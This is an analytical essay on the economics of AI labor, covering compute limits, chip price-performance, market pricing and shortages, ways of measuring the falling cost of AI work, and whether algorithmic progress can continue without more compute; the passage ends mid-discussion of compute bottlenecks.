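Physics limits computing, but the limits are very far away. One is the Landauer limit, the least energy an ordinary computer must use to erase a bit of information. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that physics would allow about 10^40 operations a year on Earth. At 10^23 operations a year for each brain-sized worker, that is enough for 10^17 virtual workers, or some ten million for every person alive. Energy is a tighter constraint if each virtual worker needs as much as a person uses today. Even then, people use only about 0.01% of the solar energy that reaches Earth, so the number of workers could still grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

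The 20 million H100-equivalents that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025 could perform about 2.5 × 10^30 operations a year at peak speed. The limit is four billion times higher, but growth of 2.5× a year would close the gap in about 24 years. Growth of 1.49× a year, the rate from better chips alone, would take 55 years. Engineering problems would almost certainly slow growth long before then. The limit applies to the total amount of computing and doesn't determine how cheap a single operation can become.

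Algorithms may have less room to improve. If training efficiency kept rising 3× a year, it would close MacAskill and Moorhouse's 100,000-fold gap between language models and human learners in a little over ten years. This somewhat supports the idea that algorithmic progress will slow first. But Erdil and Besiroglu see no particular reason to think that the brain uses computation as efficiently as possible, so the real limit could be much further off.

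### Why peak operations mislead for inference

All the price-performance figures above measure arithmetic, but a chip running a trained model often spends more time fetching data from memory. Suppose producing the next token for each user in a group takes 2 milliseconds of arithmetic and 8 milliseconds of data movement. Since the two overlap, the step takes about 8 milliseconds. It would still take that long if the chip's arithmetic speed doubled, but doubling its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it reads data, would cut the step to about 4 milliseconds and double the number of tokens the chip can produce.

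Nvidia's H200 is close to a real version of this example. It has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100 but better memory, so a measure based on operations per second would record no progress. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an analysis by the venture capital firm Wing, puts the gain in throughput at 1.9×.

For years the error was in the opposite direction. ALLPCB, summarizing Epoch AI's data up to 2023, reports that arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years (35% growth a year) and memory bandwidth every 4.1 years (18%). If those rates had also held for GPUs after 2015, when arithmetic per dollar rose 21% a year, memory bandwidth per dollar would have risen only about 6% a year. Work limited by memory bandwidth would then have become cheaper much more slowly than the trend in arithmetic per dollar suggests.

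Chip designers have since improved memory and the links between chips. *Inference Performance Index* (Li, 2026) rates AI chips in GB300 equivalents instead of operations per second. By this index, agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year, compared with 2.6× for operations per second.

If spending on inference capacity grew about 1.7×, in line with the big cloud companies' capital expenditure, each dollar bought 2.7 times as much capacity as a year earlier. Hardware would then account for 65% of the growth in capacity and spending for 35%. On the arithmetic measure, hardware's share would be 44%. The spending figure is only a stand-in, and the growth in capacity covers a single year.

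Epoch AI estimates how much memory bandwidth companies have bought by multiplying the number of chips shipped of each type by its bandwidth. But Nvidia's accounts combine sales of the H100 and H200, so Epoch AI has to model how quickly buyers switched from one to the other, using six public data points.

Even a direct measurement of tokens per second depends on how an operator uses the machine. On November 23, 2026, the benchmark group MLCommons published results for Vera Rubin NVL72, the system based on Nvidia's newest generation of chips, which Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) compares:

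| Requests at the same time | Total tokens per second | Tokens per second for each user | Wait for the first token (90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 804 | 161 | 0.2 seconds |
| 1,536 | 48,929 | 32 | 9.2 seconds |

The busy system produced 61 times as many tokens in total, because a chip that has read a model's weights from memory can use them for many requests at once. But each user got a fifth of the speed, and some waited over nine seconds for an answer to begin. A company that runs slow background jobs can therefore get far more work from a dollar of hardware than one whose customers expect instant replies.

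Manufacturers can choose the conditions that suit their chips. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports Nvidia's own measurement that Vera Rubin handles up to 30 times as much agentic coding work per megawatt as GB300, at a 35th of the cost per token. At the usual rate of 1.49× a year, a 35-fold gain would take nine years. "Up to" suggests that the figure comes from the most favorable conditions, so it is a poor guide to the average gain. Wing lists a case in which better software alone raised throughput 19-fold on the same chips. When a new system comes with new software, a simple before-and-after comparison counts gains from algorithmic efficiency as gains from the chip.

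### Production cost and market price

A fall in the cost of making chips adds to AI labor only to the extent that buyers get lower prices or better chips for their money. Sellers can keep some of the gain as profit, particularly when chips are scarce. The price buyers pay for a given level of chip performance therefore depends on competition and shortages as well as technology.

Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's relatively high margin lowers the average performance per dollar of the chips companies buy. That margin, rather than better design, could explain much of the lead Google's and Amazon's in-house chips have in the price-performance figures.

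A seller with a 75% gross margin could halve its prices and still have a 50% margin, or cut them by three quarters and sell at cost. On the 49% trend, the smaller cut would equal about 1.7 years of progress and the larger about 3.5 years. These gains can happen only once, so lower margins could speed up the growth of AI labor for several years without changing its long-run pace.

Coyle and Hampton find that the price of renting computing power from Amazon in Britain fell fastest around late 2013, as new competitors entered the cloud market, and more slowly from the middle of the decade. AI chips may be at the beginning of a similar period, because Google and its partner Broadcom have recently begun selling TPUs to outside customers. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, roughly 65% more than in the second. Because the newer chips were also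 faster, the total computing power shipped doubled, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s.

Amazon's chips are competitive at inference as well. EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) reports a test with a 744-billion-weight model in which Amazon's Trainium3 did up to 2.28 times as much agentic work per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, although the Nvidia system began its answers sooner. But buyers can't switch to the cheapest chip if it is sold out.

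Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). An AI chip needs a processor, stacks of fast memory and the packaging that joins them, so a shortage of any one part limits the number of finished chips. When memory makers can't expand quickly, customers bid up the price of memory, and servers don't get cheaper even if processors cost less to make.

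The rental market shows the effect most clearly. H100 rents rose 40% between October 2025 and March 2026, even though the chip had been on sale for years and its technology had not become worse. A customer who spent $1,000 on one-year contracts got about 590 chip-hours in October but only 425 in March. A company that increased its budget by 38% over those months would have rented no more compute than before.

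How much compute an extra dollar adds depends on the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which output rises when the price rises 1%. If this elasticity is constant, the effect of doubling total spending is

| Elasticity of supply | Compute supplied | Price of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00× | 2.00× |
| 0.5 | 1.26× | 1.59× |
| 1 | 1.41× | 1.41× |
| 3 | 1.68× | 1.19× |

In the first row, chip makers can't increase output, so the extra money only raises prices. This is roughly true over a few months. Over several years, they can build factories and expand much more, so most of the extra money buys chips. A surge in spending can therefore hide hardware progress for a while. If better technology makes compute 1.49× cheaper in a year when scarcity raises its price 1.41×, measured price-performance hardly changes.

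Something like this may have happened before the AI boom. Coyle and Hampton found that the cost of computing rose after 2015 on one of their benchmarks, which tests how fast a machine completes a single calculation-heavy task. They suggest that growing demand from applications such as AI, along with the shortages that began in 2020, may have raised the price of suitable machines.

Scarcity also weakens the growth models. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that their calculation ignores the effect of demand on the price of compute. With a saving rate of 20% and 70% of savings going to AI workers, the economy in their model spends 14% of its output on them. For the United States, that would be about $4.2 trillion a year, or 19 times Korinek and McKelvey's estimate of US spending on compute in 2025. If the elasticity of supply were 1, that increase in spending would raise the price 4.4-fold. An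 AI worker would cost about $65,000 instead of $15,000, and growth would be 11% instead of 30% until chip makers had expanded their factories.

A long shortage would also change how companies use the chips they have. Epoch AI expects a compute crunch to raise the price of frontier models for customers willing to pay, especially for agents that work with long inputs. Most everyday users would move to smaller, cheaper models, and AI companies might put more effort into serving models efficiently. Epoch AI doesn't expect those users to lose capabilities they already have, because efficiency is improving fast enough for small models to soon match today's best. Better algorithms would then keep AI labor growing while chips were too scarce to get cheaper.

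## How the answer depends on what counts as the same work

Estimates of how fast AI work gets cheaper range from less than 2× to 900× a year. Much of that spread comes from what researchers hold fixed when they track prices, which can be a token, a benchmark score, a finished task, or work that would have cost an employer a certain amount in wages. At the 2025 growth rate of American compute, this choice can move algorithmic efficiency's share of growth in AI labor from 14% to 75%.

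### The price of a token

Token prices are easy to observe but are a poor measure of the price of work. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. Prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models (1.9× a year) and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models (1.6× a year). These rates leave out most of the improvement in quality, since a mid-tier model from 2026 can do far more with a token than one from 2023.

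Customers also switch to better models as prices fall. The seminar abstract *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Bay Area Science) reports that the usage-weighted average token price stayed relatively flat even as the price per unit of intelligence fell. If a token counted as a fixed amount of work, AI labor would have grown only as fast as spending, and chips and algorithms would have contributed nothing.

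Token prices can even rise while the price of work falls. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to answer 27% of the FrontierMath problems correctly. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for a similar score that December. The total cost fell roughly threefold, so the price per token must have nearly tripled.

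### The price of a benchmark score

A better approach is to hold the score fixed and track the cost of running the whole test. Gundlach and colleagues did this for April 2024 to November 2025. They took token prices for the cheapest provider of each model from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model had used in Epoch AI's benchmark runs. This keeps a model with a low price per token from looking cheaper than it is when it writes very long answers.

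They fitted the equation

log(cost of the test) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t

where t is time in years, and β₂ gives the yearly change in cost at a fixed score. The logit of a score is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. It treats a rise from 98% to 99% as about as large as one from 50% to 67%, because both roughly double the odds. The main estimates leave out any model that cost more and scored worse than an earlier one, since a buyer who cares only about price and score would never choose it.

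| Benchmark | Models | Yearly fall in cost | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | All | 5.3× | 2.4–11.5× |
| GPQA-Diamond | Open-weight | 4.6× | 2.2–9.6× |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | All | 11.7× | 5.3–25.9× |
| Mock AIME | Open-weight | 4.7× | 1.9–11.3× |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | All | 4.7× | 0.7–32× |

Fixing software is the closest of the three to paid work, but the software engineering estimate comes from only 13 data points, and its interval includes zero progress.

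Gundlach and colleagues get their figure of about 3× for algorithms by dividing the price trend for open-weight models by the improvement in hardware prices. They attribute the faster price decline among other models to shrinking margins.

| Cause | GPQA-Diamond | Log share | Mock AIME | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 3.2× | 70% | 3.3× | 48% |
| Hardware | 1.43× | 21% | 1.43× | 15% |
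| Competition | 1.15× | 9% | 2.5× | 37% |
| Total | 5.3× | 100% | 11.7× | 100% |

The two estimates for algorithms agree closely, but those for competition don't. The competition row is a remainder, so it would also include any algorithmic progress that closed developers made faster than open ones. If OpenAI or Google found cheaper ways to do mathematics that open developers had not yet copied, the 3.3× estimate for algorithms would be too low for the industry as a whole.

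The hardware correction matters less. It assumes that the cost of a given amount of computing falls 30% a year, so a dollar buys 1.43× as much computing each year. But according to the title of the cited source, performance per dollar improves 30%, which would be 1.30×. Using 1.30× would raise the estimated algorithmic gain to about 3.5×, while using the 1.49× trend for recent AI chips would lower it to about 3.1×.

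The choice of models makes a much larger difference. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, the cost of a given GPQA-Diamond score fell only 1.2× a year, more slowly than hardware improved. They suggest that developers were optimizing many of these models for other things, such as speed. Tracking the price of the cheapest suitable model makes sense if customers keep switching to it, but *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that most firms concentrate their use on a single model. The work customers get for their money may therefore grow more slowly than the lowest available price falls.

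The rate of decline also depends on the difficulty of the work. Among models in the highest group of GPQA-Diamond scores, the cost of a given score fell 31× a year, compared with 1.7× in the lowest group. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers of more capable models may have gained more from distillation and mixture-of-experts designs. Another likely reason is that the first model to reach a high score is often large and wasteful, so there is more room to cut costs, while small models that reach a low score were already cheap. If so, the cost of any particular task would fall by 31× a year only temporarily, soon after models first become able to do it.

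### Why other estimates are higher

In an analysis published in 2025, Epoch AI chose a score that a well-known model had reached on each of six benchmarks, then tracked the lowest token price among models that did at least as well. These prices fell by 9× to 900× a year, including 40× a year for matching GPT-4 on GPQA-Diamond.

The slowest and fastest price declines both come from short series with few models. The slowest, for matching a version of GPT-3.5 on a coding test, is fitted to six models over 18 months. The fastest, for matching GPT-4o on GPQA-Diamond, is fitted to four models over seven months. In those seven months the price fell about 60-fold, from $7.50 to $0.12 per million tokens. Extending the fitted trend to a full year gives a decline of roughly 900-fold. Microsoft's small Phi 4 is the last and cheapest point in nine of the 21 series.

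The 40× estimate also depends on the fitted line. Comparing only the first model, GPT-4 at $37.50, with the last, Phi 4 at $0.12, gives a decline of about 26× a year. This comparison understates how much cheaper GPT-4's 33% score became, because Phi 4 scored 53%.

Gundlach and colleagues say their figures are lower because they count the tokens each model uses, their data start about a year later and so miss the early price collapse, and they have almost ten times as many models per benchmark. Epoch AI has since come closer to their view. It wrote in 2026 that its earlier analysis was not ideal evidence, because it ignored reasoning models and was probably unusually vulnerable to developers training for the tests. Its newer, very rough estimate is 5× to 10× a year. The FrontierMath example fits this, since a threefold fall in eight months is about 5× a year.

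Korinek and McKelvey also allow for longer answers, but still get a 16× fall in the price per answer, which is their 35× fall in token prices divided by the 2.2× growth in answer length. Answers would have had to become 3.5 to 7 times as long each year to bring the 35× down to between 5× and 10×.

That is possible for the models that set the lowest prices. The 2.2× is a trend across many models, but the cheapest way to reach a high score may be a small reasoning model that writes far more than average. Response lengths can change quickly. In Epoch AI's data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used an average of 593 tokens per problem on the mock AIME, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet used 1,436 four months later.

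Korinek and McKelvey's index probably widens the gap because it adds each new performance tier a month after the tier appears, when its price is likely to be falling fastest. Gundlach and colleagues fit one trend to models of all scores, so the slow price declines of low-scoring models lower their estimate. Both methods are valid, but the 16× figure describes a mix of work that keeps shifting towards newer and harder tasks.

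The next table applies each rate to the United States in 2025, when spending grew 2.42× and compute per dollar grew 1.30×. It divides every price decline by 1.30 to remove the effect of better chips. The price data cover different years, and only the open-weight row allows for changing margins.

| What is held fixed | Yearly fall in price | Efficiency gain | Growth in AI labor | Log share of efficiency |
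|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mid-tier token (Du) | 1.6× | 1.2× | 3.8× | 14% |
| A low GPQA-Diamond score (Gundlach and colleagues) | 1.7× | 1.3× | 4.1× | 19% |
| Any GPQA-Diamond score, open-weight models (Gundlach and colleagues) | 4.6× | 3.5× | 11× | 52% |
| An answer at the same performance tier (Korinek and McKelvey) | 16× | 12.3× | 39× | 69% |
| A high GPQA-Diamond score (Gundlach and colleagues) | 31× | 24× | 75× | 73% |
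| A token at GPT-4's GPQA-Diamond score (Epoch AI) | 40× | 31× | 97× | 75% |

The open-weight row is probably the best single guide, because it counts whole answers and largely avoids the problem of margins. In that row, algorithmic efficiency is the largest source of growth, ahead of spending at 37%, but its lead is much smaller than the 16× figure implies.

### The rising cost of the newest work

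All these estimates concern work that some earlier model could already do. The cost of running the best model available has instead risen by 3× to 18× a year on the three benchmarks that Gundlach and colleagues studied. That range is very uncertain, since only five to seven models set a record on each benchmark. Newer models are often larger and reason for longer. In one extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles.

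The price of inference can fall while the cost of achieving a record score rises. If the price falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the previous one did.

Suppose a company's inference budget grows 2.4× a year. The cost of any given task falls to a tenth each year, but the hardest task AI can do costs three times what the hardest task cost the year before. Task A is the hardest in year 1 and costs $10. Task B first becomes possible in year 2 and costs $30 that year, and task C first becomes possible in year 3 and costs $90. The table shows how many of each task the company could buy each year with its whole budget.

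| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $100 million | $240 million | $576 million |
| Task A | 10 million | 240 million | 5.8 billion |
| Task B | None | 8 million | 192 million |
| Task C | None | None | 6.4 million |

The supply of task A grows 24-fold a year, but the supply of the newest work falls by 20% a year, from 10 million tasks to 8 million to 6.4 million. If task B cost 18 times as much as task A had, the company could buy only 1.3 million in year 2. In both cases, the supply of the newest work grows only if spending rises faster than the cost of a frontier task.

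So people can look at the same industry and disagree about what drives it. A company that processes invoices sees its work become almost free because of better algorithms and cheaper chips, while a laboratory that always needs the best model sees its bill rise and concludes that progress depends on money. But money alone isn't enough, because no amount of it could have bought task B in year 1.

### Counting work in human wages

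A frontier task may cost more because it is longer. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from paying more for the same task. Larger tasks also cost more when people do them, so a higher cost per task doesn't necessarily make AI less competitive with them.

Suppose task A takes a person one hour, task B three hours and task C nine. AI doing the newest work then replaces 10 million human hours in year 1, 24 million in year 2 and 58 million in year 3. This supply grows 2.4× a year, as fast as spending, so the cost of replacing an hour of human work stays at $10. Measured this way, better chips and algorithms make longer tasks possible but don't make the newest work cheaper per hour.

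The cost per human hour of work rises only if frontier costs grow faster than task length. Tadepalli cites METR's estimate that the time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes half the time, has doubled every 131 days since 2023, or grown 6.9× a year. The cost per human hour would fall by more than half each year if frontier costs rose 3× a year, but would increase 2.6× if they rose 18×. The cost figures come from short benchmark questions and the time horizons from longer software tasks, so combining them can't settle which case is closer to the truth.

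In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord tried to answer that question with a 2025 METR chart that plots time horizon against cost. The chart puts human software engineers at about $120 an hour. At the task lengths where each model was least expensive, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about 40 cents for work that would take a person an hour, and o3 cost about $40. Longer tasks cost much more per hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, while o3 reached $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half.

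Ord considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs at the frontier are rising exponentially, but it looks weaker than that. The chart covers few models, and METR estimated the costs of OpenAI's newer models from those of the older o1, so the true figures may be several times lower. Dividing cost by the time horizon can also exaggerate the hourly rate, because success on tasks well beyond the horizon helps raise the horizon, and those tasks need a larger budget. The evidence still shows that a model's hourly cost can vary enormously with the length of the task, so a single wage for AI workers is misleading.

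If AI lowered the wages of people who do the same work, AI labor measured in wages would appear to shrink even if its quantity didn't. Counting human hours, or using the wages of a fixed year, avoids this problem.

### Whether many cheap workers can replace a better one

Counting two tasks in the same unit assumes that enough of one can substitute for the other. It can sometimes do so when a computer can easily check answers, because a weak model can keep trying until it succeeds. METR (2026) cites results for AlphaCode, an early programming model, whose accuracy rose from close to 0% on the first attempt to over 15% with a thousand attempts and over 30% with a million. The increase from a thousand attempts to a million therefore only roughly doubled the accuracy.

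Without an automatic check, someone has to choose among the answers. METR also cites a study in which common methods for choosing, such as majority voting, stopped improving much after several hundred attempts. Cheap workers are therefore better substitutes in programming and formal mathematics, where a computer can test the result, than in work that depends on judgment.

Tadepalli's model of AI research shows what happens when AI can't do some of the necessary tasks at all. The tasks are complements, meaning that a lot of one is a poor replacement for another. If AI can do a share α of them and has unlimited compute, research output reaches at most

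L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

where L is the number of human researchers and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Tadepalli sets at 0.61. Suppose AI can do half the tasks:

| AI workers per human researcher | Research output compared with humans alone |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0× |
| 10 | 4.3× |
| 100 | 5.5× |
| Unlimited | 5.9× |

Going from ten AI workers per researcher to a hundred raises output by less than 30%. If AI could do 80% of the tasks instead of half, the limit on how much adding AI workers can multiply output would rise from 5.9× to 62×. But greater capability can't replace having many AI workers, because a small number would be spread over more tasks.

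The evidence is mixed on what kind of progress newer models bring. METR quotes one study that found the gains came mainly from doing more tasks, more reliably, and another that found newer models also used tokens more efficiently. If the gains are mostly in what AI can do, fixed-score prices don't capture the most valuable part of algorithmic progress. They correctly measure growth in AI labor as defined here, but a tenfold increase in that labor could produce much less than a tenfold increase in value.

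### Whether benchmark gains carry over to economic value

Customers' choices suggest that benchmark scores miss much of what customers value. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same measured intelligence. Yet open models' share of tokens stayed below 30%, according to a passage from the paper quoted in *Tokens Aren't Fungible*. Customers may be paying extra for reliability, speed or convenience, or open models may do worse on real work than closed models with the same scores. Epoch AI thinks heavily distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and are more brittle elsewhere. If so, some of the price decline at a fixed score reflects a decline in quality that the score doesn't measure.

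But customers do value higher scores. The German newsletter *LLMs werden radikal billiger* cites a finding that the median intelligence score of models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 in January 2025 to 0.44 at the end of the year. Firms responded to lower prices by buying better models as well as more tokens.

Korinek and McKelvey calculate that if all the quality gains in AI services had passed directly into final output, real US GDP would have grown an extra 2 percentage points in 2024 and 4 in 2025. They present this as an upper bound, and measured GDP growth has remained moderate. They suggest that one reason is that people use powerful models for simple tasks or for tasks with little benefit. An AI model that answers an easy question at one-sixteenth of the previous cost has become much more efficient, but the answer may still be worth only a few cents.

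They also expect the relevant comparison to change. Today's price indexes compare a model with its predecessors, but once AI can do most of a job, employers will compare its price with a human wage. The price of AI services may then fall more slowly or even rise. A slower decline would partly reflect customers' willingness to pay, so a price index would understate algorithmic progress.

### What data would settle the matter

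The most useful evidence would come from running the same realistic tasks every few months, with many models and at several budgets. For each task, researchers would record the success rate, the tokens, the chip-hours and the time a person needs. They could use chip-hours to separate the effect of algorithms from the effects of margins and hardware prices, and human times to check whether frontier tasks cost more because they are longer. METR adds that the costs should include everything the agent uses, such as computing for its experiments, and that agents should know their budget in advance, because a sensible plan for a day's work differs from one for a week's.

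Better data on efficiency would also reduce the uncertainty in Tadepalli's forecast of whether AI research could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of that uncertainty, compared with 24% for the model's five other inputs together.

AI companies already hold some of this information. Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 task categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how much AI has automated each one. It has published only aggregate shares, so outsiders can't see which tasks became cheaper and which became possible for the first time.

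## Whether algorithmic efficiency would keep improving without more compute

Researchers have measured algorithmic progress only in years when developers were rapidly increasing their compute, so we can't infer from the measured rates how fast algorithms would improve on a fixed stock of chips. Progress could slow without more compute for two reasons. Some methods save a larger share of the compute in large training runs than in small ones, so part of the past gain appeared only because runs kept growing. Researchers also need chips to test new ideas, so without more chips they may find fewer improvements. There is reasonable evidence that growing runs raised past estimates of algorithmic progress. It is far less certain how much the search for new methods depends on compute, but this probably matters more for how long AI labor could keep growing.

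### Methods that save more in larger runs

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which innovations produced the gains in training efficiency from 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues had used published results to estimate those gains at about 22,000×, but hadn't worked out where most of them came from.

The experiments began with a small, 3.6-million-weight version of the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The team changed one component at a time and measured how much compute the model then needed to reach the same loss, a procedure called ablation. Moving a step called normalization earlier in each layer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. A better optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, reduced it by a factor of 1.67. The choice of learning-rate schedule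 changed it by less than 5%.

Switching from an LSTM, a leading type of language model before the Transformer, to a modern Transformer with all the newer components saved 7.9×, less than the 21.7× predicted by multiplying the components' separate savings. One likely reason is that an old component does worse in an otherwise modern model than it did in the models of its own time, so testing components one by one exaggerates how much each new one saves. Including published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens raises the total to about 76×, still far below 22,000×.

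Most of the difference seems to come from the size of training runs. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and fitted the curve

loss − 1.9 = A · C^(−α)

where C is training compute, A is a constant, and 1.9 is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can predict text exactly. The exponent α was 0.093 for Transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs, so extra compute helped Transformers more. To reach a loss of 5.3, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer. To reach 4.4, it needed 29 times as much. The gap roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. A Transformer with older components had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern one, so those components save about the same proportion at any size.

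A correction to how developers divide compute between model size and training data also mattered more at larger scale. Influential advice from 2020 was to use most of a growing compute budget for bigger models, with only a little more training data. In 2022, researchers found that model size and data should grow at the same rate. Following the old advice wasted little compute in the small training runs it was based on, but much more in large ones.

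The next table extends these results to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the paper's figure for training budgets in 2023.

| Change | Saving at 2023 compute | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. The remaining 2.6× gain over 11 years is only about 1.09× a year.

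Algorithmic progress is harder to separate from compute because its measured rate depends on the baseline. The algorithmic efficiency of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers rises 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't rise at all when measured against ordinary Transformers, because the mixture-of-experts design needs about half the compute at every size. Developers already have Transformers, so the growing lead over LSTMs comes from giving Transformers more compute. That part of the growth would end when training runs stopped growing, even though it is usually counted as algorithmic progress.

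The exact numbers are sensitive to extrapolation, because the largest models in the experiments had under 30 million weights and the table extends their curves to runs tens of thousands of times larger. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total would be 485× or 35,860×, even if the curves still matched the measured loss at 10^16 operations. According to Tadepalli, an earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930×. Researchers have also tuned Transformers far more than LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The conclusion that scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain holds up under the paper's own checks, but it covers only training, and only up to 2023. The paper includes no experiments on data, and reinforcement learning and reasoning have since become major sources of progress.

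Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic's training runs have been fairly small, which suggests that progress can continue without much larger ones. If the runs grew only a little, scaling up the same methods can't explain most of the company's progress.

If training compute stopped growing, developers would keep the efficiency gains they had already made. Suppose a new method makes training 4× more efficient in a run of 10^26 operations and 8× more efficient in a run of 10^27. A company that stays at 10^26 keeps the 4× gain for every later model but never gets the further doubling. If its researchers then find another method, they get whatever gain it gives at 10^26. Progress would therefore slow, but it would stop only if researchers also stopped finding new methods.

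The effect on inference is less clear. Small models benefit least from scale-dependent methods. At 10^16 operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms may have improved only about 20× over the whole period, less than the 32× they expect from a decade of hardware progress. Yet the cost of running open-weight models at a fixed score has fallen about 3× a year, excluding hardware gains. Distillation and longer training of small models explain part of this. If the largest models stopped growing, developers could keep distilling existing ones but would eventually use up much of that gain.

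### Ideas that get harder to find

New methods come from research, and economists often describe research with an equation from the growth economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of algorithms, dA/dt is how fast it rises, R is research input, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most one, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. A positive β means that ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows why:

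growth rate of A = δ · R^λ / A^β

If research input (R) stays constant while algorithms improve, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (A) falls, so steady growth requires ever more research. When A grows at a steady rate, that rate equals λ/β times the growth rate of R. Economists call λ/β the return to research. With a return of 1, efficiency doubles each time research input doubles.

Tadepalli estimates that staff at leading AI companies, a measure of research input, has grown about 2.4× a year. If that rate had always held, all the research done so far would amount to only about 14 months of work at today's pace. If λ and β both equal one, efficiency rises in proportion to all the research ever done. In that case, if research input stopped growing, the next doubling of efficiency would take 14 months, and the following two would take 28 and 56 months.

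AI could change this pattern, because more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. R then rises along with A, even if a company hires nobody and buys no chips. Progress speeds up if the return is above one, because each improvement adds more than enough research to offset the greater difficulty of the next, and continues but slows if the return is below one.

### Compute as a research input

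AI research needs chips for experiments as well as people or AI systems to think of them. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, include both by treating research input as

R = K^0.67 · L^0.33

where K is compute for experiments and L is research labor. The exponents come from a rough guess that companies spend 59 to 75% of their research money on compute. If companies balance their budgets sensibly in a competitive market, each input's exponent equals its share of spending.

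They then estimate the return from data on OpenAI since late 2022. They measure growth in log points, the natural logarithm of the growth factor, so 1.1 log points a year means 3× a year. Compute spending grew 1.3 log points a year and staff grew 0.85, so research input, a weighted average of the two, grew about 1.15. Training efficiency grew about 1.1, and dividing that by the growth in research input gives a return of roughly 0.96.

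That figure applies when both research inputs grow. With fixed chips, doubling the number of AI researchers raises research input by only 26% (2^0.33), and the effective return falls to a third of its previous value, or 0.32. When Ho and Whitfill estimated returns from counts of published papers instead, their central figure for language models was higher, at 1.89, but a third of that is still only 0.63. By these estimates, AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips would not produce a self-sustaining acceleration.

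The return may not need to be cut this much. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on such models. More efficient algorithms then increase both research inputs, and the return goes back to 0.96. But this holds only if experiments on models of the same ability remain useful. If researchers always have to test their ideas near the frontier, and the frontier model uses as many chips as before, better algorithms don't increase the number of useful tests.

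Small experiments may fail to reveal the value of a method whose advantage grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some such methods could even perform worse than existing ones at small scale before overtaking them. Josephson (2025) similarly argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. A shortage of chips could therefore keep researchers from recognizing the most valuable ideas, as well as reduce how many ideas they can try.

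### Whether researchers can replace compute

The formula with exponents of 0.67 and 0.33 assumes that the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, σ, is one. A lab with few chips might use extra researchers to choose experiments more carefully, or to learn more from small ones. σ is above one if this works well, and close to zero if every idea needs its own large experiment.

The next table shows how much research input would rise if a lab had many more researchers but the same chips, assuming that labor and compute start with equal weight.

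| Elasticity | 10× the researchers | 100× the researchers | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0× | 1.0× | 1.0× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2.0× |
| 0.83 | 2.8× | 6.0× | 32× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6× | 35× | No limit |

Compute can limit research and still allow a very large acceleration. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* finds that, in the case in the third row, unlimited AI researchers would speed up algorithmic progress about 30-fold. But with an elasticity of 0.5, they could at most double research input.

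Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from the choices of four companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that minimizes its costs should respond according to

log(compute per researcher) = σ · log(wage / price of compute) + constant

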